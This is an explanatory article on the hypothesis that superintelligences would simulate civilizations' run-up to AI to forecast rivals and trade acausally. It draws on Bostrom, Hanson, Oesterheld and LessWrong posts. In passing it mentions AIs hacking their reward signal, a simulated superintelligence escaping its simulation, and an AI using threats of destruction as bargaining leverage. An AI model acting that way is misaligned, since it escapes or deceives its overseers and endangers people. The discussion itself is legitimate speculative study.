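# Would superintelligences simulate AI transitions to learn about other civilizations' AIs?

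## What is the proposal, and where does it come from?

A superintelligence is an AI, or a group of AIs, far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one, but a few philosophers, programmers and forum writers have asked what a mature one would do with its computing power. Some of them think it would simulate many civilizations like ours, each up to the point where the civilization builds its own superintelligence, to learn what kinds of AI arise elsewhere in the universe and what goals they have. If these writers are right, a great many simulated people may believe they live in the last years before advanced AI, and people alive today have some reason to wonder whether they are among them.

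An AI transition is the period in which a civilization goes from having no AI as capable as itself to having superintelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is as generally capable as the members of the civilization that built it, and a civilization's pre-AGI history is its history up to that point. A transition simulation is a simulation of a civilization's run-up to superintelligence, run to learn what AI results. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) calls this a "singularity simulation". An ancestor simulation is a civilization's simulation of its own past. Base reality is the world that is not a simulation.

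### The steps of the proposal

The plainest short statement of the reasoning is *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI*, a post of about 2016 on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss reasoning and the risks of AI. A superintelligence, the post argues, has practical reasons to find out what other AIs exist. Some may be enemies. Others may be partners in acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on its prediction of what the other does in return. But the superintelligence cannot visit these other AIs, so the best way to learn about them is to simulate how they may have come into being. That process is full of accidents, and a single run would reveal little. The superintelligence would therefore run many, changing the conditions slightly each time, and see how often each kind of AI turns up. (Statisticians call this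 a Monte Carlo method.)

Suppose that out of 10,000 simulations, 7,000 end with an AI that seizes territory as fast as it can, 2,000 with an AI that looks after its makers and doesn't expand, and 1,000 with no AI. The superintelligence can use these results as a rough forecast of its neighbours when deciding, for instance, how much of its resources to devote to defence.

*Our Reality: A Simulation Run by a Paperclip Maximizer*, a 2025 LessWrong post, gives two reasons to simulate the history that leads to a foreign AI rather than simulating the AI directly. (A paperclip maximizer is the standard example of a superintelligence whose goal has nothing to do with human welfare.) First, evolution can produce far fewer kinds of mind than there are possible kinds of superintelligence, so it makes sense to sample evolved species and observe what they build. Second, a simulated superintelligence might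 find ways to affect the world outside its simulation, whereas simulated humans are safe and take little compute.

The weakest part of the proposal is the claim that simulating origins is the best way to learn about distant AIs. The 2016 post asserts this without arguing for it, and its author admits to having written it in a rush. One commenter saw no reason to waste so much effort on "entire inefficient minds" in order to investigate anything. Even if superintelligences would badly want to know about each other, they might find out with less effort and without simulating people.

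The superintelligence has one AI transition to work from, the one that produced it. It may have records of this transition that it lacks for any other, such as who built what, which designs failed, and how close a different laboratory came to finishing first. Turchin and colleagues expect a future AGI to have "an instrumental need to explore its origins", meaning that the knowledge would help it with almost any goal, and they give the search for other AGIs as one reason. The superintelligence could test its methods on its own transition. If a simulation that starts from the world of fifty years earlier never yields anything like the AI that actually appeared, there is little reason to trust the same method about species nobody has seen. It could also change the starting conditions, for example by letting another group finish first or moving a war by ten years, and run the simulation again.

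Simulators who only ran variations on human history would learn about the AIs that humans might have built, but much less about AIs whose makers evolved on another planet, and most of the AIs worth knowing about may be of the latter kind. So the proposal needs simulations of merely possible civilizations as well as replays of a real past. Turchin and colleagues draw this distinction and reach the odd conclusion that a real Earth may never have existed if the simulators are aliens trying out different starting points for biological evolution.

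### Bostrom's simulation argument

The proposal builds on an older and better-known argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, considers civilizations that reach what he calls a posthuman stage, at which they have most of the technology that physical law allows. He argues that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilization at our level ever reaches that stage; almost no posthuman civilization is interested in running ancestor simulations; or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation. The argument rests on a formula for the fraction of people with human-type experiences who are in simulations:

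f_sim = (f_P · f_I · N_I) / (f_P · f_I · N_I + 1)

- f_P is the fraction of human-level technological civilizations that survive to the posthuman stage.
- f_I is the share of those posthuman civilizations that want to run ancestor simulations. A civilization also counts if only a few of its members want to, provided they can afford a large number.
- N_I is the average number of ancestor simulations that the interested civilizations run.

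The 1 in the denominator stands for each civilization's one real history. Bostrom's derivation starts with another term, the average number of people who live in a civilization before it becomes posthuman, but this cancels out because he assumes that a simulated history contains as many people as a real one. A transition simulation that covered only the last few decades before a civilization became posthuman would contain fewer people, so it would count for less.

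Suppose that out of a thousand civilizations, a hundred become posthuman (f_P = 0.1), one of those hundred is interested in ancestor simulations (f_I = 0.01), and that one runs a million of them. There are then a million simulated histories and a thousand real ones. The product is 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, so f_sim is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 per cent. If the interested civilization runs a hundred simulations instead, the product falls to 0.1 and f_sim to about 9 per cent.

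The argument therefore depends on N_I being enormous, which Bostrom supports with estimates of computing power. He multiplies 100 billion humans by 50 years each, 30 million seconds a year and 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for a brain, and concludes that simulating all of human mental history would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations. (The product is about ten times larger, but this doesn't affect the argument.) On the estimate he uses, a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10^42 operations per second, enough to simulate that history in a tiny fraction of a second. A posthuman civilization might own a great many such computers. If N_I is that large, f_sim is close to 1 unless f_P or f_I is close to 0, which gives the three alternatives.

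If a fraction x of all people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and you have no information about whether experiences like yours are more common inside or outside simulations, then your confidence that you live in one should also be x. Bostrom calls this a "bland indifference principle". He suggested spreading one's confidence roughly evenly over the three alternatives, rather than concluding that we live in a simulation.

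The formula doesn't explain why a posthuman civilization would run ancestor simulations. It represents interest only as a number, f_I, and it takes N_I, the number of simulations that interested civilizations *do* run, from an estimate of how many they *could* run. Bostrom briefly discusses motives. He notes that many humans would run ancestor simulations if they had the means, but that posthumans may lose the desire, and that such simulations may have negligible scientific value to minds so superior. Even a civilization with a strong interest in its own past might want only a handful, and the example above shows that the result depends heavily on whether it runs a handful or a million.

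The transition proposal tries to supply the missing reasons to simulate: one that would apply to superintelligences with very different goals, which bears on f_I, and one for running a large sample, which bears on N_I. A commenter on *Our Reality* who had never found simulation arguments plausible changed their mind because earlier versions had "lacked a reason that someone would want to simulate a reality like ours."

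The proposal also changes who the simulators are likely to be. Turchin and colleagues present this as a repair to Bostrom's argument, because aliens or their AIs could still simulate humans even if humanity dies out before it can simulate anything. This repairs less than they suggest, since Bostrom's f_P is already an average over all human-level civilizations and does not depend on what happens to ours. The proposal does change f_I and N_I, which now have to cover simulations of other civilizations' histories as well as the simulator's own.

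### Three shares that are easy to confuse

People arguing about this subject often conflate three questions. What share of all simulations are of pre-AGI histories? Do simulated people who seem to live before AGI outnumber unsimulated people who really do? And what share of all minds are those simulated people?

A toy case shows how they differ. Suppose there is one real civilization, in which 100 billion people lived before AGI, and its superintelligence runs a million simulations. Nearly all of these model things like proteins, engines and weather, and contain no people. A hundred are transition simulations with 100 billion people each. The superintelligence also later creates 10^20 minds of other kinds, all of whom know that AGI was developed long ago.

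| Question | What to compare | Answer in the toy case |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all simulations | 100 transition simulations out of 1,000,000 | 0.01 per cent |
| Simulated against unsimulated people who seem to live before AGI | 10 trillion against 100 billion | 100 to 1 |
| Share of all minds | 10 trillion out of roughly 10^20 | one in ten million |

Bostrom's f_sim is only the share in the middle row, which is 99 per cent. The other two shares are minute in the same world. A critic who argues that a superintelligence would have better uses for its computers may therefore be right about the top and bottom rows without changing the middle one. Likewise, evidence that simulated people far outnumber real ones doesn't show how a superintelligence spends most of its effort. Commenters discussed this point on LessWrong in 2024, under the post *Are we so good to simulate?* One was responding to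 the claim that a simulator with finite resources would simulate only a few of the astronomically many things it could simulate with little computation. The commenter replied that a few are enough, because as far as anyone knows there is only one real human history for them to outnumber.

These counts give every mind the same weight. The weight given to a mind or an experience is called its measure, and Turchin and colleagues consider making it proportional to the energy the computation uses. A simulated person who runs on a millionth of a brain's energy would then count as a millionth of a person. Even so, by their arithmetic, a billion such simulations would outweigh one real history. The 2016 LessWrong post argues for counting observer-moments, which are brief stretches of one observer's experience. This choice matters if a simulator runs a few decisive hours many times and the quiet years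 only once.

### A short history

The idea of simulating an AI to influence it is older than the idea of simulating civilizations to learn about AIs. A 2024 LessWrong post, *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, traces the older idea to a message that Rolf Nelson sent to the SL4 message board in 2007. In Nelson's scheme, humans who fear a hostile AI resolve to simulate such AIs later if things go well. A hostile AI can then never be sure it is in base reality, which gives it a reason to spare its makers. The two ideas use similar simulations and are often discussed in the same threads.

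The learning version seems to have started in forum comments. One LessWrong commenter said they had proposed in 2011 that superintelligences would simulate their origins to keep expansionist aliens from swallowing their civilization, and another posted similar thoughts in 2012. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, gave the idea its first full presentation that year in *Why Now?*, a talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference about the future of AI. Tallinn (2012) imagined superintelligences too far apart ever to meet, which simulate one another to have someone to talk to. He also described an efficient way of searching through possible histories that would produce many simulations of the moments just before superintelligence. He called all of it "just a hypothesis". His closing slide thanked Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Carl Shulman, among others, so people may well have been discussing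 the idea before anyone wrote it down at length.

The LessWrong post of about 2016 turned the idea into an argument about probability, addressed to people who work on AI. In 2019, Turchin and colleagues included the idea in a catalogue of possible simulations, alongside "Fermi simulations", which a civilization would run to find out why it sees no aliens. They judged these two kinds of scientific simulation to be among the most probable, along with simulations meant to resurrect the dead, to entertain, or to control what most observers experience. They guessed how many simulations of each kind there would be and did not derive the figures.

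Since 2024 the discussion has picked up again, still mostly on forums. In 2025 *Our Reality* drew a long thread and several follow-up posts. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, replied that he had already posted much the same thought, and called it "a big pile of speculation that I don't take very seriously". At about the same time, a veteran LessWrong writer who in 2010 had seen interest in ancestors as the main motive for running simulations listed several newer motives, including the study of how superintelligences are distributed. In 2026 the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objected to all arguments of this kind. He argued that scenarios in which one lives in a simulation are sceptical scenarios, like those in which an evil demon deceives us, and deserve a low probability before any counting begins.

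## Why would a superintelligence want to predict rivals it may meet?

*Our Reality* uses "paperclip maximizer" for any superintelligence that grabs as many resources as it can, whatever it wants them for. As such an AI spreads through space, it may meet another doing the same, so it has to decide how much of its resources to put into its military. Matter used for weapons can't be used for its other goals, but a rival may take whatever the AI can't defend. The best amount to put into weapons depends on what the rivals are like, so the AI has a reason to run simulations to learn about them.

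The post adds that superintelligences able to infer each other's values could fight fewer destructive wars and make mutually beneficial trades before they meet. Suppose one AI wants raw mass and its neighbour wants to protect planets with life. If they agree that the first will take the dead stars and leave living planets alone, each gives up very little. If neither knows what the other wants, both may build fleets they don't need.

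Knowing a rival's values also helps the weaker side in a bargain. In Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, a new superintelligence concludes that an older one will almost certainly destroy it. The younger AI could spend thousands of years building weapons that ruin whole regions of space, and use the threat to negotiate a conditional surrender. The threat works only if the older AI cares about what the weapons would ruin, so the younger one needs to know what the older one wants.

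The 2011 proposal about expansionist aliens, which its author recalled in a discussion of Tallinn's talk, has the same defensive purpose. A commenter on *Wanted*, a LessWrong thread that collected arguments that AIs would have a use for humans, argued that many superintelligences, even one that wanted only gold atoms, would preserve their history and study their origins intensely for clues about the aliens they might later encounter. The commenter did not claim this of all superintelligences, or even of 99 per cent of them. Another commenter agreed about the motive but expected such study to take up only a tiny portion of an interstellar civilization's resources, since further effort would yield fewer and fewer insights.

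### A reason that fits almost any goal

The gold-atom example relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to adopt some of the same behaviours because those behaviours are useful for almost any goal. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) summarise the argument in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* and credit it to Steve Omohundro and Bostrom. Extra resources help with nearly everything, and an agent that protects itself is more likely to be around to pursue its goal. Forecasting rivals is not one of their examples, but it follows from the same argument, because a strong rival threatens both the agent and its resources.

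An AI wouldn't have to be a paperclip maximizer to want to predict its rivals. A commenter on *Our Reality* objected to the post's title, arguing that an AI that shared its makers' values might expand just as fast and would also want to know whom it was going to meet. Even an AI that didn't expand would have to think about neighbours that were expanding.

Some superintelligences might not try to predict rivals. An AI that cares only about the next thousand years has no reason to prepare for a meeting a hundred million years from now. Others might have been built to avoid the subject. *distant SIs*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, recommends this unless the makers are extremely confident in their AI, because an AI that models alien civilizations in detail might mistreat the simulated minds or create a hostile superintelligence inside itself, which could then escape. This advice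 would restrain AIs whose makers kept control of them, so a paperclip maximizer, whose makers did not, is the least likely to follow it.

### Would it ever meet anyone?

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, offer the best-known estimate. They model what they call "grabby" civilizations, which expand in every direction at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, and keep those regions unless another such civilization displaces them. Three numbers determine how these civilizations are spread over space and time:

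- The power n comes from the idea that life has to get through several "hard steps" on the way to advanced civilization, each of which would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps by time t rises as t^n. From the history of life on Earth, the paper takes 6 as a middle estimate and 3 to 12 as the plausible range.
- The timescale k sets how early grabby civilizations appear. The paper estimates it by treating humanity's own date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, as a typical starting date for one.
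- The expansion speed s comes from the empty sky. If grabby civilizations spread slowly, we should probably see some of their huge regions. If they spread at close to the speed of light, any civilization near enough for us to see would usually have arrived already, and we would not be here to look. The paper infers a speed of more than half that of light.

On these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants become grabby, they could meet another grabby civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. If n is 6 and civilizations expand at half the speed of light, the middle half of the estimated meeting times runs from about 490 million to 2.2 billion years, with a 1 per cent chance of a meeting within 19 million years.

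All of this rests on one planet's history and on our not having seen any aliens. Hanson and his co-authors propose grabby aliens to explain why humans have appeared so early, when most of the universe's habitable time seems to lie ahead, around small stars that burn for trillions of years. If those stars can't support advanced life, humans are not so early and the case for grabby aliens weakens. Hanson and his co-authors reply that this alternative explanation requires advanced life to follow a path close to Earth's.

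*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the empty sky is evidence against civilizations that conspicuously use the energy of whole galaxies, but is compatible with machines that spread quietly. If so, the empty sky is weak evidence about how fast anyone expands. Hanson and colleagues allow for a version of this, in which alien regions look only subtly different from the rest of space. Their estimate of the time until a meeting would still hold, because it depends on n and humanity's date, not on expansion speed. It would fail if we could be living inside an alien region without noticing. Quiet expansion also makes forecasts more useful, since an AI that cannot see its rivals has to infer them.

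Cosmic expansion puts a limit on who can meet whom. The expansion of space is speeding up, so light that leaves our galaxy today will never reach galaxies that are now more than about 16 billion light-years away. A civilization spreading at half the speed of light can cover about half that distance. Two such civilizations that start now will meet only if their starting points are less than about 16 billion light-years apart, and a sphere of that radius holds some 35 billion galaxies, at the density Hanson's paper uses. (That is a count of average galaxies, which are much smaller than the Milky Way.)

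*Our Reality* correctly lists the expansion of the universe and the rarity of intelligent life among the reasons its thesis might be false, but rarity would have to be the main one. Grabby civilizations would have to be about a thousand times rarer than the sparsest case in Hanson's range before a typical one could expect to meet nobody. That is quite possible, because the range comes from a model that assumes grabby civilizations exist, and nobody has observed one. A superintelligence would presumably know more than we do about the origin of life, and might be able to tell whether it was likely to be alone. If it was, it would have little strategic reason to predict rivals.

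A superintelligence that expected to meet other AIs would want to learn about the civilizations whose AIs it was likely to meet, not a fair sample of all civilizations. The post argues that it would therefore run more simulations of early civilizations, since their AIs have more time to spread. This fits Hanson's simulations, in which the earliest grabby civilizations tend to end up with the most territory.

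### What a forecast is worth

Suppose an AI owns 100 units of resources and expects to meet one rival. The rival is either a raider, which takes half of what an undefended neighbour owns, or a settler, which takes nothing. The AI can use 20 units to build a defence that keeps any raider out. If a fraction p of rivals are raiders, an undefended AI keeps 100 − 50p units on average, while a defended one always keeps 80. The AI should therefore build the defence if p is above 0.4.

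Now suppose the AI doesn't know p. It thinks there is an even chance that raiders make up 70 per cent of rivals and an even chance that they make up 20 per cent.

| | Raiders are 70% | Raiders are 20% | AI doesn't know which |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units kept without a defence | 65 | 90 | 77.5 |
| Units kept with a defence | 80 | 80 | 80 |

An AI that doesn't know the true frequency arms and keeps 80 units. An AI that learns it will arm if the frequency is 70 per cent, keeping 80 units, and won't arm if it is 20 per cent, keeping 90 on average. These outcomes average 85, so the forecast is worth 5 units, a twentieth of everything the AI owns.

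The forecast has value only if some result would change what the AI does. If the two possibilities were 60 and 90 per cent, the AI would arm in either case, so even an accurate forecast would be useless. The same is true of 5 and 30 per cent, where the AI would never arm.

A real military budget can take any size, and this makes the result less stark. Suppose that spending D units cuts the expected loss to raiders from 50p to 50p · e^(−D/5). The AI then wants to minimise

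D + 50p · e^(−D/5)

and the best budget is D = 5 ln(10p), as long as p is above 0.1. An AI torn between 70 and 20 per cent would spend about 7.5 units. If it knew the answer it would spend 9.7 or 3.5, and it would be better off by about 0.9 units on average. Between 60 and 90 per cent the gain is only 0.1. Almost any information is now worth something, but it is worth a good deal less than in the all-or-nothing case.

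These gains come from knowing how common raiders are, but it is better to know whether a particular rival is a raider. In the table's example, an AI that could tell would arm only against raiders and would keep 91 units on average. An AI that had already found another civilization might simulate it. A commenter on *Dreams of AIXI*, another LessWrong thread, described simulations in which aliens come across an early humanity and try to predict what it will do. But if the AI could recognise a raider on sight and still arm in time, it would not need to know how common raiders are.

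The faster two civilizations expand, the less notice a superintelligence would get of its rival. If they start a billion light-years apart at the same moment and both expand at half the speed of light, then, ignoring cosmic expansion, their frontiers meet after a billion years. The first light from the rival reaches the approaching frontier about 330 million years before that. At nine tenths of the speed of light, the notice shrinks to about 29 million years. It approaches zero as the speed of expansion approaches that of light. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *Once we can see them, it's too late* takes its title from this limiting case.

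Twenty-nine million years is still a long time to build weapons, but if the frontier is already moving as fast as the AI can travel, nothing sent later from behind can catch up before the two sides meet. The frontier has to rely on what it carries and what it can make from the matter around it, so the AI has to decide some things in advance, such as which designs to send and how much matter to leave unspent near the edge. Watching a rival spread wouldn't show how it behaves at a border, since raiders and settlers both expand. The two sides could exchange messages, but a raider has good reason to claim to be a settler. An AI that knew how common raiders were could better judge how far to believe that claim.

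An advance forecast therefore has some value, although less than the table suggests, and it could justify more than a million simulations. If the true frequency of raiders is 45 per cent, and each simulation ends with either a raider or a settler, the AI loses about 3/n units on the sliding scale to the error that remains after n simulations. If the AI owns a million galaxies, one unit is 10,000 galaxies. After a thousand simulations it loses about 30 galaxies. After a million it loses about 3 million stars, and a second million simulations would save half of them. On Bostrom's estimates, one planet-sized computer could simulate another million complete human histories in about a second.

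The commenter who expected diminishing returns was right that the work would take a tiny portion of the AI's resources, but that could be enough to run an enormous number of simulations. Bostrom's N_I is the number of simulations that interested civilizations run, so it can be large even if the simulations use a tiny share of their resources.

This calculation assumes that the simulations are right on average. Extra runs only reduce the error from having a small sample, which is about one percentage point after 2,500 runs. If the method makes raiders appear three points too often because the simulated species differ systematically from real ones, the next billion runs will barely improve the forecast. An AI with a nearly perfect method would run a vast number of simulations, while one with a rough method would run a few thousand for each kind of civilization and put the rest of its effort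 into improving the method.

Simon Lermen wrote in 2026 that the strongest case for ancestor simulations Lermen had heard came from Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares argued that superintelligences might use them to predict each other's preferences, but conceded that he found this unlikely. Lermen is more doubtful still, and thinks a superintelligence would have better uses for its resources, such as planning for war or cooperation with other superintelligences. If simulations take as few resources as Bostrom's figures imply, that is a weak objection. A better one is that a superintelligence might be able to predict its rivals without simulations. *Our Reality* concedes that game theory may make all superintelligences predictable to one another. One commenter on Lermen's post would prepare for war with an unknown superintelligence by building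 weapons and studying very advanced game theory.

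## How could simulations help it cooperate with minds it can never contact?

However fast a superintelligence expands, it will never reach most of the universe, and other AIs may control parts of the rest. It can't fight these AIs, sign treaties with them or even send them a message. It may still care what they do, because many goals have no geographical limit. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible wants them everywhere, including places where only another AI could make them.

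### A trade between two AIs that never meet

*The Hour I First Believed*, a half-joking April Fools' Day post by Scott Alexander on Slate Star Codex, gives an example of a deal that might tempt such an AI. One superintelligence wants to protect all sentient beings. Another, in a different universe, wants to make paperclips, and a small civilization is in its way. Both would gain if the paperclip AI left the civilization alone and the protector turned one of its spare, uninhabited stars into paperclips.

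Say that each favour costs 1 unit to the AI that does it and is worth 10 units to the AI that receives it.

| | Paperclip AI spares the civilization | Paperclip AI destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| Protector makes the paperclips | Each gains 9 | Protector loses 1, paperclip AI gains 10 |
| Protector makes none | Protector gains 10, paperclip AI loses 1 | Neither gains anything |

Whatever the other AI does, each is 1 unit better off if it refuses. (This is a prisoner's dilemma.) But if both refuse, each misses out on 9 units. Acausal trade is a way out for AIs that can predict each other:

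1. The protector has an accurate model of the paperclip AI, and knows that the paperclip AI has an accurate model of the protector.
2. The protector works out how the paperclip AI would respond to each policy it might adopt. If its policy is never to make paperclips, the paperclip AI foresees this and destroys the civilization. If its policy is always to make them, the paperclip AI destroys the civilization anyway, since the paperclips will come regardless.
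3. The protector therefore adopts a conditional policy. It will make the paperclips only if its model predicts that the paperclip AI will spare the civilization in return.
4. The paperclip AI reasons in the same way and adopts the matching policy. Each predicts that the other will keep the bargain, and both do the favour.

The two minds exchange no signals. Alexander suggests thinking of their bargaining as one negotiation that happens twice. Each has a model of both parties, so each can simulate the whole negotiation alone and trust that the other's simulation ends the same way.

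If each AI fully simulated the other, the simulated AI would have to simulate the first, and so on without end. The AIs would need to avoid this regress, perhaps by proving facts about each other's programs. The matching policies also allow both AIs to refuse, so each needs some reason to expect both to cooperate.

The protector also can't observe the paperclip AI, but it has to know that such an AI exists, what it wants and whether it reasons in the required way. One way to find out is to simulate how AIs come into being.

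### Cooperation without a particular partner

Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes a kind of cooperation that doesn't require anyone to predict any particular agent. Oesterheld calls it multiverse-wide superrationality, but it is now more commonly called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

The idea comes from a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised. In Oesterheld's version, twenty people receive the same letter. Each can reply with C, which gives every other participant $2, or with D, which gives the sender $5. They can't communicate, and each cares only about their own money. Each gets $5 if everyone replies D and $38 if everyone replies C. But D pays the sender more whatever the others do. For example, someone who replies D when all the others reply C gets $43.

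But the letter also says that the organiser chose the participants because they think alike about odd problems like this. If you settle on C, you therefore have evidence that the others are settling on C too. Let x be the amount by which each of the others is more likely to reply C if you do than if you don't. Replying C is then worth an extra 19 × $2 × x, or $38x, and costs $5, so C is the better choice if x is above about 13 per cent.

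Oesterheld argues that agents in a very large universe are in much the same position. An agent that cares only about reducing suffering might live somewhere with little suffering left. It can produce 1 more unit of what it wants, or 100 units of what agents elsewhere want, such as art, science and happy societies. Somewhere else, an agent that loves art has run out of easy ways to create more, and is surrounded by misery it could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, one agent's decision to help the other is evidence that the other will help too.

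Nobody has to repay anybody. A can help B, who helps C, who helps A, and it makes sense for A to help B even if B is too weak to help anyone, so long as B would cooperate if it could. In Oesterheld's simplest model, a large number of agents always make the same choice. Each can produce b_u units for itself or b_other units for each of k others picked at random. If they all help, each receives k × b_other on average, so helping is better whenever

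k × b_other > b_u

Even with a single beneficiary (k = 1), an agent should help whenever it can serve someone else's goal more efficiently than its own. Oesterheld concludes that all cooperators should pursue the same weighted sum of their goals. An AI that accepted this would need to estimate which goals cooperators across the universe have and how common each goal is.

### What the AI has to know

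An agent can't trade usefully with others if it doesn't know what they want. Oesterheld illustrates this with a queen who wants only paperclips and a king in another universe who wants only staples, each with a hundred tons of steel. If staples and paperclips are equally easy to make, the two gain nothing by trading, because every ton of steel the queen makes into staples is a ton she can't make into paperclips. If she also doesn't know exactly which staples the king cares about, the ones she makes will be worth less to him than the ones he could make himself, and both will do better if they ignore each other.

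How precisely an AI needs to know other minds' values depends partly on how those values are distributed. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, so an AI that understood everything about them except boredom might fill the universe with one pleasant experience, repeated forever. Oesterheld thinks this overstates the problem, since a monotonous but happy world is still much better than one full of suffering. A cooperator also doesn't need to match the values of one particular species, because benefiting many cooperators is enough. Acting on a slightly wrong estimate would still benefit somebody if values spread over one continuous region, but nobody if they fall into a few tight clusters with nothing between them. Simulating many histories would show which is closer to the truth.

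Simulations would also show which civilizations to leave out of this cooperation. Oesterheld imagines aliens who care only about their own species. That species couldn't exist under our laws of physics, so nobody here can do anything for them. He also imagines aliens who care only about new mathematics and are so good at it that outside help is worthless to them.

The simulations would have to include the building of the AI as well as the evolution of its makers. In *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs*, Oesterheld expects the values of such AIs to depend on both what their makers wanted and what they were able to build. Some civilizations will settle for a crude approximation of their values, and others will end up with an AI that has learned to manipulate its own reward signal and cares little about what happens elsewhere.

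The gain from trade depends on how well the AIs know one another's goals. Suppose ten AIs in different places have different goals but reason alike and make the same choices. Each can do one favour for each of the other nine, giving up 1 unit of value per favour. A favour is worth 5 units to the recipient if the giver is right about the recipient's goal and nothing if it is wrong. If the giver has a chance q of being right, a favour produces 5q − 1 units on average, so the AIs gain from trading favours only if their guesses are right more than one time in five.

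Now suppose each AI runs n simulations and does a favour for every goal it sees in them. Each of the ten goals appears in 5 per cent of the simulated histories, and the other half produce no AI that would cooperate. The chance that an AI sees a particular goal is 1 − 0.95^n, so each AI's average net gain is 9 × (5 − 1) × (1 − 0.95^n).

| Simulations run by each AI | Chance of having seen a given goal | Average net gain per AI |
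|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 14.4 |
| 50 | 92% | 33.2 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 35.8 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 36.0 |

The early simulations bring most of the gain. Rarer goals would take longer to find, and fewer AIs would have them and benefit. If a goal turns up in one history in 10,000, the AI needs about 30,000 simulations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Like the forecasts of rivals, the example also assumes that simulated histories produce the same mix of AIs as real ones.

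An AI can't pool results with AIs it can't contact, so each trader has to run its own sample of simulations, largely duplicating the others' work. If most civilizations ended up with such a trader, and each trader ran a hundred simulations, then by Bostrom's formula simulated histories would far outnumber real ones.

### What it might want from distant minds

In Tallinn's talk, the AIs want someone to talk to, but light seems very slow to a mind that thinks very fast, and travelling to find company wastes energy. Tallinn argues that in a computable universe, an AI that communicates with another AI is interacting with a computation running somewhere else, and it could run the same computation itself. If two AIs each interacted with an accurate simulation of the other, this might be indistinguishable from a real conversation. To find good partners, an AI would simulate many physically possible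 superintelligences, reusing computation where their histories overlap, and pick the most interesting and useful ones.

Simulating another AI is like having a real conversation only if the simulated AI has a real counterpart that is simulating back. Without one, the simulating AI still learns what such a mind would have told it, which could be valuable. But an AI that only wants good conversation has no reason to care how common each kind of mind is. It could stop after finding a few it likes talking to, whereas an AI that wants to trade needs a representative sample.

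At the end of the Slate Star Codex post, Alexander suggests that some superintelligence might also simulate different values in different circumstances to see which ones make good bargaining partners. If someone is kind to a beggar, distant minds that are in some way like the beggar might become friendlier to values like that person's. Alexander admits that this idea needs more thought, but it would explain why a simulator would want to watch ordinary people make choices instead of only recording which AI they build.

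An AI might also want to know what distant AIs value because its makers designed it to. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, considers what people might do if they can't work out in time how to give an AI good values. As a long shot, they could give it the goal of following the lead of other superintelligences, hoping that some of those have values close to human ones. In one version, the AI searches its own model of the world for alien superintelligences and, without contacting them, works out what program each would send if a message appeared asking for one.

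Another version uses acausal trade. The makers give their AI a desire for some trivial object, which Bostrom calls a cookie, to exist in as many distant places as possible. The cookie might be a particular one-megabyte file. Other AIs can make it at almost no cost, and may do so in return for some influence over how this AI uses its resources. Suppose the AI's satisfaction is

U = U1 × (1 + 0.1 × U2)

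where U1 is how well it achieves its main goal and U2 is the fraction of independently created alien AIs that have made the cookie. If U2 rises from 0 to 1 per cent, U rises by a thousandth. If U1 is proportional to the number of galaxies the AI uses, and it owns 100 billion of them, it should be willing to give up as many as 100 million for that. (Bostrom puts it at a billion, which is ten times what the formula gives.) Bostrom then assumes that the aliens capture only 1 per cent of this, that only 1 per cent of them have any human-friendly values, and that such values get only 1 per cent of the say among those. Humans would still end up with a hundred galaxies.

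Bostrom doesn't propose that anyone simulate histories, and the cookie trade requires little precision. An alien AI that wasn't sure which file to make could make a septillion different ones. When favours take so few resources, guessing can replace much of the research.

Simulated histories would be more useful for deciding which AIs to listen to. Bostrom wants the AI to ignore superintelligences that other superintelligences created, because otherwise an alien could gain influence by making copies of itself. The AI's makers might also think that some origins tend to produce friendlier AIs. They could tell their AI to prefer, for instance, AIs that grew out of something like a copy of a brain, or AIs whose makers reached some earlier milestone a certain time before building them. A simulation of the civilization that built an alien AI would include this history, which a model of the finished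 AI might leave out.

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, gives a newly created superintelligence a broader reason to study the others. The "cosmic host" is the being or beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale, which might be old civilizations, superintelligences, simulators or gods. Its members could settle on common norms without contact if each models what the others will choose and acts accordingly. Bostrom thinks a new superintelligence would have moral reasons to respect these norms, and also prudential ones, since the host might then treat its interests better.

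The newcomer has to know the norms to follow them. The norms might give equal weight to every civilization, every person, or every joule of free energy, or they might give more weight to older civilizations. Bostrom warns against picking whichever scheme seems fairest to us. A superintelligence would be better than humans at working out the norms, though Bostrom doesn't suggest simulation as the method.

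Simulating many AI transitions would be a good way to learn the norms if they reflect what most AIs want. But if they reflect what the strongest members want, the newcomer needs to know how AIs behave long after they take over, which simulations that stop at superintelligence don't show. Simulations would show which norms are likely if a host exists, but no number of them could prove that one does.

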